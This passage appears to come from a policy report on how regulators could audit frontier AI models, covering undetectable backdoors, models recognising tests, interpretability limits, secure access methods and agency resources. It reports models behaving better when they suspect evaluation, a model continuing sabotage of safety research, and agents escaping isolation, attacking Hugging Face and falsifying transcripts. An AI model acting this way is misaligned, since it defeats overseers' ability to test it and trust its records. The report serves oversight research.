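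The other result covers auditors who have the weights and the training data, but only for a much simpler kind of model. The developer draws one layer of weights at random, leaves it fixed, and trains only what comes after it. A dishonest developer can tamper with the draw. Goldwasser and co-authors proved that no efficient test can tell the tampered weights from honest ones if a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe.

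Training changes every layer of a large language model, unlike the models in the proof, so the proof does not show that backdoors in large language models are undetectable. It does rule out any general guarantee that a model has no backdoor if a scan of its weights finds none. The backdoors in the proof are also undetectable only by tests on the finished model. An agency could prevent them by supplying the random numbers before training and checking that the developer used them, which is another reason to want a record of the training run.

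### Models that recognise tests

A model that can detect when it is being tested can behave differently during the test, even if nobody planted a hidden trigger in it. This matters to regulators because, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, policies often require extra safeguards only if a model shows dangerous abilities when tested.

Models have quickly come to recognise tests more often. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, remarked on being tested in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, and gives a figure of 20.6% for a later model. Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, when Apollo examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, the model recognised tests so often that Apollo gave this as a reason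 it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

By December the numbers had risen further. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which, in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is true or acting on it, and a cautious model might do so everywhere. But a tester can no longer assume that the model treats the scenario as real.

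Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers need to see inside models. Reading a model's written reasoning reveals its suspicion that it is being tested only if it writes that suspicion down. When Anthropic examined an earlier model, Mythos Preview, it found written signs that the model recognised a test 0.8% of the time. Using probes and a tool that puts activations into words, Anthropic found unwritten signs 6.5% of the time.

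Apollo also has evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, removing remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another set of runs, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. In a test it recognised, o3 would therefore have looked safer than it was.

The o3 experiment needed only the ability to edit the model's reasoning, and not its weights or activations. It is a good argument for more than black-box access, though not by itself for all that Apollo wants. The more direct case for white-box access is steering, in which the tester finds the pattern *v* in the activations that goes with test recognition and weakens it while the model works:

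$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

with *α* setting the strength. If the model behaves worse afterwards, its good behaviour probably depended in part on thinking it was being tested. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo wants outside testers to get the same controls. It earns its place in the industry by running such tests, so it has an interest in the answer, but the EU has already accepted part of the argument. The means to change a system's state during an interaction are on the list of what the AI Office may request.

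The case has become stronger since Apollo made it in May, because models now do more without writing anything down. AISI found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model tested could solve problems that would take the student about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

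### How far to trust the internal methods

Written reasoning is becoming less informative, but auditors cannot assume that activations will make up for the loss. AISI's blue team had full access to the weights and still did worse than chance. The rules also forbade its opponents from training the models against white-box detectors, a restriction that a dishonest developer would not face. Earlier research had shown that such training can work, so an agency would have to keep its probes secret from the companies it inspects.

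In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which builds such tools, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to methods with measurable uses. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

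Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team has moved away from trying to understand a model's mechanisms completely, which proved difficult, towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Lindsey considers looking inside models more urgent than before, because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Translating activations into text is going well enough that Anthropic uses it to monitor models in use, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. SAEs also remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work on a new variety.

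Anthropic's published figures for Mythos 5.2 show how much can remain unclear even with full access. For each transcript in an automated audit, an investigator with interpretability tools looked for signs that the model treated the situation as a test, and a judge scored those signs from 1 to 10. The score was 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, meaning that recognition had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a regulator can't correct the test results for this effect and can only trust them less.

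AISI has the same difficulty with its own results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acting as a research assistant at an AI laboratory sabotages safety research. In a later round, AISI found no case of Mythos Preview starting sabotage itself, but when the model took over with sabotage already under way, it continued 7% of the time. AISI gives models' growing ability to recognise tests as one reason for caution about such findings. If the developer allowed it, AISI's testers could repeat the scenario with the recognition pattern suppressed. Worse behaviour would be a reason to investigate further, but unchanged behaviour would reassure them only if they had suppressed the right pattern.

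## How much access an audit needs, and how to give it safely

An agency with full access to a model can still reach the wrong verdict, as AISI's blue team did with most of the models in its game. Access also burdens the developer, for example by taking up staff time and raising the risk that the model is stolen. Before demanding more access, an agency would want to know how much each additional kind improves an audit, and whether the developer can provide it without handing over copies.

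### What more access adds

Most earlier studies looked at access on its own. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho varied it together with the number of queries and the auditor's computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as the auditor, and used the size of these networks as a measure of computing power. With the least access, the auditor received only the model's answers. The next level added the scores or probabilities behind the answers, and further levels added the activations of the model's layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

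They tried this on three tasks. The results for the second and third are AUCs, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Task | Models audited | More access | More queries | A larger auditor network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10, if the auditor network is not too small | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
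| Detect answers that the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | Raises the average AUC from 0.50 to about 0.7 | Help up to about 100 per model, but only with more than the answers | Rarely helps |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | The first layer adds 0.13 to the AUC, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Add about 0.17 without layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

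The fairness task measures the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as the shares of women and men it would approve for a loan. An auditor can estimate this gap from the model's answers alone, and the main problem is having too few of them. If a model approves about half of each group, an estimate from 100 applications has a standard error of 0.1, which could hide serious discrimination. With 10,000 applications, it falls to 0.01. An agency checking a hiring tool for bias should therefore ask for more queries before it asks for the weights.

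In the second task, a dishonest developer receives one application and returns the model's answer to a different one. With only the answers, the auditor did no better than chance, however many queries it made, because a "yes" doesn't show which application produced it. The activations in the model's layers do contain information about the application, and those from the layer closest to the input were especially useful. A developer could try to fake the activations too, but it would have to make them consistent across several layers.

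For lie detection, access to one layer of the model made up for having far fewer transcripts. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one layer reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts and no layers. With both 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.98. Nearly all the benefit of access in this experiment came from the layer nearest the output, although Apollo Research wants outside testers to have full white-box access. The amount of access needed also depended on the model. Using only the text of the replies, the auditor scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, the only model where deeper layers kept helping.

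These scores are for the kind of lie the auditor had trained on, in which the model had been instructed to deceive. Goyal and colleagues then tested the same auditors on other kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knew something when a user said they wanted to cause harm. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the AUC was close to 0.5 for two models. Extra training transcripts often made results on the new kinds of lie slightly worse. An agency rarely knows in advance how a model might deceive it, so 0.67 is a more realistic guide than 0.99.

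The experiments did not test access to the training data or the weights, which the researchers leave to future work, so they don't show whether inspecting the training data would be more useful to an agency than inspecting the activations. The first two tasks also used tiny classifiers with five inputs each. Still, an agency can use the results to negotiate. If a developer refuses access to a model's internals, the agency can accept more queries instead for a fairness audit, but it should refuse that trade if it suspects that the developer is tampering with the answers.

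### Three levels, and the problem with labels

The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches each to a phrase in the code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable | Phrase in the code |
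|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A large jump in abilities | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results | "more innovative" |

They treat time separately from access, because a tester who has the weights for three days may learn less than one who has an interface for a month. Evaluation periods range from no time before release to more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* lists CAISI among the evaluators that lack both the time and the access for rigorous tests. Even after weeks of work, AISI's blue team ran out of time for the test that would probably have exposed Oak.

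People already define the levels differently, as they do the older terms. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while a later report that adopts their levels puts it in the middle level and adds full training data to the top level. An agency would do better to list the items it wants, as the EU's 2026 regulation does.

### The developers' case against wider access

Developers worry most that someone will copy their models' weights. Anyone who does so has the whole model without having paid to train it, and can remove any safeguards. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody soon published the weights on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

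Trade secrets are harder to protect, because a person can carry them away without copying anything. An evaluator who has seen how one company mixes its training data may unintentionally use that knowledge when advising another. Even outsiders with limited access can work out some of a model's dimensions from the probabilities it returns. Every additional person who can read the training corpus adds to the privacy risk. Company staff also have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often in the busy weeks before a release.

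Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated these risks for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies. They found some risk in every kind of access. Querying a model and seeing its test results carried the least risk overall, and permission to change its internals carried the most, because an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. They rated access to training data as high-risk for accidental exposure and for helping a rival reproduce the model's abilities.

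The top rating is a problem for auditors, because further training worked better than any other method in AISI's game. But the danger is much smaller if the auditor trains a separate copy that never reaches customers and that the developer deletes afterwards. Someone could still steal that copy, so it needs the same protection as the original.

The ratings are expert judgements, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of the real cases in the report involve people other than evaluators, such as a Google employee accused of stealing secrets and a contractor who left a folder open to the public. Google supported the project, and the report does not cover access by government regulators. Charnock and colleagues consider a leak by evaluators unlikely and think that safeguards from other industries can probably deal with most of the risk. A government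 agency has no product to sell, but spies could still target any copies of the weights it kept, so it has good reason to examine the weights without taking them away.

### Restricted interfaces

The simplest way to do this is to leave the weights on the developer's servers and let the auditor send requests. To test for lies, an auditor might upload 3,000 transcripts and ask for each one's average activations at one layer. The server checks that the auditor has permission, runs the model on each transcript and returns the results. For Llama 3.3 70B, the results would take up about 50 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights. This gives the auditor the most useful part of the access in the lie experiment without handing over a copy of the model. The auditor could also upload a few training examples, have the server fine-tune a copy of the model on them, and question that copy.

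Hurel and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, hardware security keys, and permissions limited to the task. They also want developers and evaluators to log and review sessions, which conflicts with the European Commission's power to have such logging switched off. A neutral third party could keep the logs sealed and open them only if something leaked.

The auditor has to trust that the server is running the right model. A developer could connect the interface to a better-behaved version, and an auditor who saw only answers would be unlikely to notice. A hash of the weight file doesn't solve this, because the auditor can't see which file the server loaded. If the model is already on sale, the auditor can buy an ordinary account, send the same questions through it and compare the answers. For an unreleased model, the agency would need someone present when the developer loads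 the weights, or a technical proof that the server is using the right file.

### Supervised rooms

An auditor can also go to the material, as the lawyers in the American copyright cases did. The developer loads the corpus or the weights onto machines with no outside connection. The auditors hand in their phones, work with agreed tools, and ask permission before taking out any results. Companies in other regulated industries already use review rooms, escorts and background checks.

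A room works well for searching text, but examining a large model takes far more computing power. Loading the 810 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 405B requires at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training the model further takes many more. The room therefore needs a connection to the developer's cluster, so the agency again has to verify what the cluster is running. If the developer checks everything that leaves the room, it also sees the agency's evidence before the agency's lawyers do. The two sides could limit the check to weights, code and personal data, and assign it to someone who does not work on the model.

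### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read. It could let an agency run a secret test on a secret model:

1. The agency and the developer agree on a program that runs the test and releases only certain results, such as a score. Both read its code.
2. The chip loads the program, computes its hash and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. This is called attestation.
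3. Each side checks the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the agency sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test, releases the agreed results and deletes the rest.

Hiding the questions from the developer stops it from training the model to pass them, and the agency can't leak the weights because it never holds them. The same arrangement would work for a training corpus. A data protection authority could search it for 500 people who had complained, without giving the company their names or receiving anybody else's data.

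OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested the idea with AISI and Anthropic in 2024. The pilot used a small public model instead of a commercial one, so it showed that the steps work but not that they work on a model the size of Claude. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties still have to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for very large computations.

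An agency that uses an enclave has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer, and has to trust that the chip can resist attacks by its owner. The second assumption became harder to defend in October 2025, when American researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer would have if it hosted the audit in its own data centre. With a stolen key, the developer could forge the attestation and read the agency's questions. Placing the machine with a third party would make this much harder.

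The program also does only what both sides agreed in advance. This works for a fixed list of questions, but auditors looking for a hidden objective choose each step based on what they have just found, so they can't specify the whole search beforehand. The agency also still has to establish that the weights inside the enclave are the ones the company sells, because the enclave shows only which program ran.

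### Hiding the questions with cryptography

Companies sometimes adapt to what regulators look for. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to find fraudulent advertisements, then run the same searches itself to delete the advertisements before the regulators found them. The regulators therefore saw fewer fraudulent advertisements than Meta's ordinary checks would have left on the platform.

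*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and proposes a defence. It first shows how easily a company can cheat in an ordinary fairness audit. If the auditor sends 400 applications, half from each group, the company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers.

In their method, the auditor and the company first agree on a long list of candidate cases. The company runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers by sending a short digest, so it can't change them later. The auditor then picks a random part of the list and fetches only those answers, without revealing which ones it picked. It does this through private information retrieval. In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted 1 for the answer it wants and an encrypted 0 for each of the others. The company multiplies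 every answer *a*ᵢ by its encrypted number *b*ᵢ and adds up the results:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Enc}(b_i)\,a_i = \mathrm{Enc}(a_j)$$

The zeros drop out, leaving an encrypted copy of answer *j* that only the auditor can decrypt. One request to an 8-gigabyte database took under four seconds.

The auditor also includes some test cases for which it already knows the model's real answer, for example from an ordinary customer account. If the company changed *m* of *n* answers, the chance that *k* such cases reveal it is

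$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

where *q* is the chance that the company fails to recognise a test case. The method is meant to raise *m*, because a company that doesn't know which answers the auditor will look at has to falsify more of them.

Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for several data sets, including one of American criminal defendants in which a model's predictions differed by race. To hide half of that difference from an ordinary audit, a company would have to change 39 of 1,389 answers, and 50 test cases would catch it 68% of the time. Under the new method, the company would have to change 156 of 2,778 answers, and 50 test cases would catch it 90% of the time. For a data set in which one group made up 8% of the cases, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

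The improvement depends on how cautious a cheating company is. Changing 156 answers removes the whole difference between the groups, which a company would do only if it wanted to be fairly sure of passing. A company willing to accept roughly even odds of passing could change 78 answers. That is the same share as in the ordinary audit, so the company would be no easier to catch.

The company also still sees the whole list of candidates. This matters little for loan applications, but it rules the method out for secret questions about biological weapons, because the company could train the model on the entire list. The experiments used small yes-or-no classifiers, and nobody appears to have tried the method on a language model. The researchers call it a proof of concept.

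### Evaluators who stay

Interfaces, rooms and enclaves all work best when the auditor knows what to ask for, which somebody working inside the company can find out. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, one of the people who set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023 now thinks the government needed teams "inside and alongside the frontier labs", but the staff had neither the money nor the access for it.

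Some private evaluators have had more access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

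In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The comparison with banks is generous in at least one respect, because bank examiners work for the government and the bank can't make them leave, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

Redactions are also a bigger issue than the word "narrow" suggests. In November METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. That may be a fair reason to keep the evidence from the public, but it would be a poor one for keeping it from a regulator, which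 can read trade secrets without publishing them.

A public body could copy the standing presence, the employee-level accounts and the rule against vetoes. The AI Office can already request the access that a developer gives its own staff, but only for a particular evaluation. A permanent team would be especially useful for checking training runs, because these checks rely heavily on records that the developer has to keep from the start. A resident official could ask for the random seed, the order of the data and a schedule of checkpoints on the first day of a run. The agency would have to rotate its officials, since those who spend years at one company may start to see problems as the company does.

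MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission audits of their compliance from independent private auditors and publish summaries. The report also describes a pilot by AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, as one way to give auditors secure access to non-public information.

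### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure evaluations are useful, now that major AI companies have committed to giving outsiders access. An auditor can work inside a company and still be unable to show that its records are complete or that the published findings leave out nothing important. An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 faced both problems and partly solved each.

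In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI invited three researchers to its offices, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days there, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could and couldn't do.

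The two sides had agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they worked together and whether they tried to hide it. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training, which is the most important question for a training-level audit. The researchers could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

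OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. The researchers pointed out the gaps, and by the third visit they had about 1,300. To check whether these were enough, they used a second set of records, a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

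An agency could use the same check on training records. It could pick 100 jobs at random from a data centre's scheduling system and look for each one in the developer's list of training runs. If the list left out 5% of the jobs, the agency would have a 0.6% chance of finding no omissions. The check works only if the developer hasn't edited both sets of records. In this case the agents themselves had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, so an auditor can't assume that a log is accurate just because no employee has edited it.

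The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the analysis. It made errors that took them some time to notice. The same model had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them about what the other agents had done. A public body would do better to use a model from a different developer and run it on machines inside the building, so the transcripts don't have to leave.

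OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR put a statement at the top of the public report saying that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text said so. METR had included a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models. Any agency that publishes redacted findings could easily do the same.

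METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but its researchers write that knowing a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again influenced some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions.

The outside investigators started while OpenAI's own staff were still investigating, and their return visits substantially changed the findings. A public body could copy both practices but should not accept the same terms. An agency with legal powers could choose its own questions, search the records directly and see the full report even if the public could not. It could also order the company to preserve the model and let investigators question it in isolation.

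## Staff, money and computing power in the agencies

The outside investigators at OpenAI had far more transcripts than they could read. An agency with the legal power to demand records would face the same problem on a larger scale, because somebody would still have to search the corpus, replay the training steps or build the probes. The AI Office, AISI and CAISI are the public bodies closest to being able to do this work. The figures in the table come from different dates, and some are estimates.

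| | AI Office (EU) | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | More than 140 by mid-2026, with 38 more announced that July | About 250 in August 2025; roughly 100 by another count in May 2026 | Probably fewer than about 80 |
| Technical staff | Most of the 40 or so people in the safety unit, and perhaps most of the office | About 90 in August 2025 | Unknown |
| Annual budget | Unknown; €46.5 million in funding reported in 2025 | About $80–90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million a year from a loan for 2025 and 2026 |
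| Computing power | Unknown | Priority access to national AI supercomputers | Unknown |
| Outside contractors | Research groups hired through a tender of about €9 million | Partners in universities, companies and government; spending unknown | Unknown |
| What it publishes | Guidance and forms for developers | Research and many test results, though it keeps some private | No model assessments since June 2026 |

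### Where the figures come from

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, gave the AI Office's staff numbers in an answer to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen said that most of the staff had technical backgrounds, but it is unclear whether she meant the safety unit or the whole office. The safety unit's headcount is more relevant here because the unit deals with the most capable models. The office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, so the unit had little more than one person for each.

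Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes AISI's own figure of 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. Nine months later, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, gives roughly 100 employees. The lower figure may count only researchers, since nobody seems to have reported that the institute lost more than half its staff.

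No official headcount for CAISSI appears to be public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that AISI had more than three times CAISSI's staff, so CAISSI would have had fewer than about 80 people if AISI still had 250. It also put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISSI's, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put it at about eight times. The ratios differ largely because Transformer includes a $10 million government loan spread over two years, which brings CAISSI's funding to $15 million a year, while ABC News counts only the $10 million from Congress. Both ratios imply that AISI receives between $80 million and $90 million a year.

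Data protection authorities and audit offices can be much larger than CAISSI, but few of their staff work on AI. France's CNIL has about 300 staff and started its AI department in 2023 with five of them. GAO has about 3,500 staff and a budget of around $800 million.

### What the money buys

IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that price, $10 million would pay for 28 people and no computing power. IFP thinks a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and that carrying out all its tasks under the White House's AI Action Plan would take $84 million. IFP is campaigning for a bigger centre, but it published its staffing assumptions, so others can check its method.

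Congress has considered smaller increases. The administration requested $27 million for the 2027 financial year, and in June a House committee approved a bill authorising $20 million a year until 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

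CAISSI spends most of its effort on how models behave. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six teams, which test models for hacking and biological skills, measure how well models work in real settings, write guidelines and brief officials. One team assesses data poisoning and other attacks. None of the listed activities involves inspecting a developer's training data, training-run records or model weights, though the centre may do some of this without listing it.

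The assessments CAISSI used to publish were also mainly tests of behaviour. In September 2025, for example, it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISSI could search them for backdoors without asking permission. IFP says the government can't yet tell whether foreign models contain backdoors, and describes building tests for them as an open research problem, a view that the TrojAI programme's results support.

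The AI Office buys some of its expertise from outside. Its tender of about €9 million has five lots on kinds of risk and one on testing AI agents. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. FAR.AI and two partners, with three subcontractors, have three years to work out how a model could help someone cause such harm, develop tests, try to defeat models' safeguards and brief the Commission on new developments. FAR.AI mentions no work on training data, training runs or weights, though its summary is much shorter than a contract. If the six lots are equal in value and all last three years, each is worth about €500,000 a year, less than the cost of two technical employees at IFP's rate.

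The AI Office seems to want its own staff with deeper technical skills. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications from people who know large-scale pretraining, interpretability, data poisoning, the security of model weights, confidential computing (the technology behind enclaves) or AI auditing. The Commission expects to fill about 40 contract posts during 2027, if the budget allows, but these also include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff.

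AISI has the broadest published programme of the three. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* sets out six areas of risk, from cyberattacks to manipulating people, and describes more than 80 automated tests for cyber skills alone. One group works on post-training so that the systems AISI tests perform as well as current methods allow. AISI researchers have also practised some of the methods a training-level audit needs, in the poisoning experiment with 72 models and in the sandbagging game.

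But AISI ran both experiments on models that researchers had trained themselves or adapted from public ones. According to The Star, the institute's staff do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. AISI therefore has relevant skills but no right to that information, and the AI Office, which has legal powers, is still recruiting people who could use them.

### Pay and slow hiring

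In 2025 the AI Office advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which its staff pay little tax. AISI pays up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and more for senior leaders. Technical staff at the top AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told a House hearing that CAISI could use more resources and that testing experts could easily earn more in industry, FedScoop reported.

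AISI also pays far less than the companies but has hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so pay can't be the only obstacle to recruitment. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and CAISI requires US citizenship. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy.

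Hiring at the AI Office takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs in the meantime. In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160, but Virkkunen later put the number at just over 140. At least two of its staff moved to AISI in 2025. That autumn, the safety unit had no permanent head and the office still had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the post had closed in December 2024.

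Recruitment picked up when the new powers began. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Some of these may be the same jobs as the contract posts for 2027, so the two numbers shouldn't be added. Applications for the contract posts closed in September 2026. Successful candidates start on one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years at most. Because of this limit, officials may have to leave when their knowledge of how a company records its training runs is most useful.

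CAISSI was not recruiting for any of its six teams at the end of September 2026.

### CAISSI's changes of leadership and its silence

CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people partly attributed this to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of NIST has been acting director since. (AISI's director was also an interim appointment in May 2026, but a stable senior team worked under him.)

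In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Budd raised this in a letter to two White House officials (Senator Budd's office, 2026), noting that reports of the halt closely followed an executive order of 2 June. The order told the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Secrecy may be reasonable for the details of a cyberattack, but it also keeps other agencies' auditors and outside researchers from learning from CAISSI's methods or finding its mistakes.

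CAISSI formally reports to the director of NIST, but in November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

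CAISSI lacked influence before. Earlier in 2026 the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISSI seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, but according to Transformer its results had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. The same article says that OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding several weaknesses in their new models and CAISSI with none. AISI could report its findings directly to both companies and publish much of its work, even though it has no more legal power over them than CAISSI.

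### The price of a thorough test

A model that fails to break into a network after an hour of computing might succeed after ten. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheaper tests can therefore understate the danger, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's summary of its briefing, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agency with a small computing budget may report a model as safer than it is, and readers can't tell this from the published result unless the agency also publishes how much computing it used.

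IFP's $84 million plan budgets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $5.7 million a year. That would pay for one to three replays of 1% of a very large training run, with almost nothing left for other tests. IFP based the plan on CAISI's current work, which includes no replays, so an agency that took on training-level audits would need a larger budget, divided differently.

AISI is much better placed because it has priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. Isambard-AI could finish such a replay in under a week if the whole machine were free, but AISI shares it with university researchers, and no developer has agreed to supply the checkpoints.

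The AI Office could save money by using the developer's own machines. This would suit probes and further training, but it would be less suitable for a replay intended to catch a dishonest developer, because the office would have to trust that developer's computers.

### How many public auditors, and for which work

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine auditing regimes from other industries to work out who should audit advanced AI. The regimes were mostly American and included those for aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear power stations. The paper scored each one on how severe and uncertain the risks were, how hard claims were to verify, how sensitive the information was and how few companies dominated the market. Public bodies did more of the auditing where these scores were high, as with aircraft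 and nuclear power. Private auditors did most of it for radio devices and company accounts, where there are many products or firms to check and mistakes do less harm.

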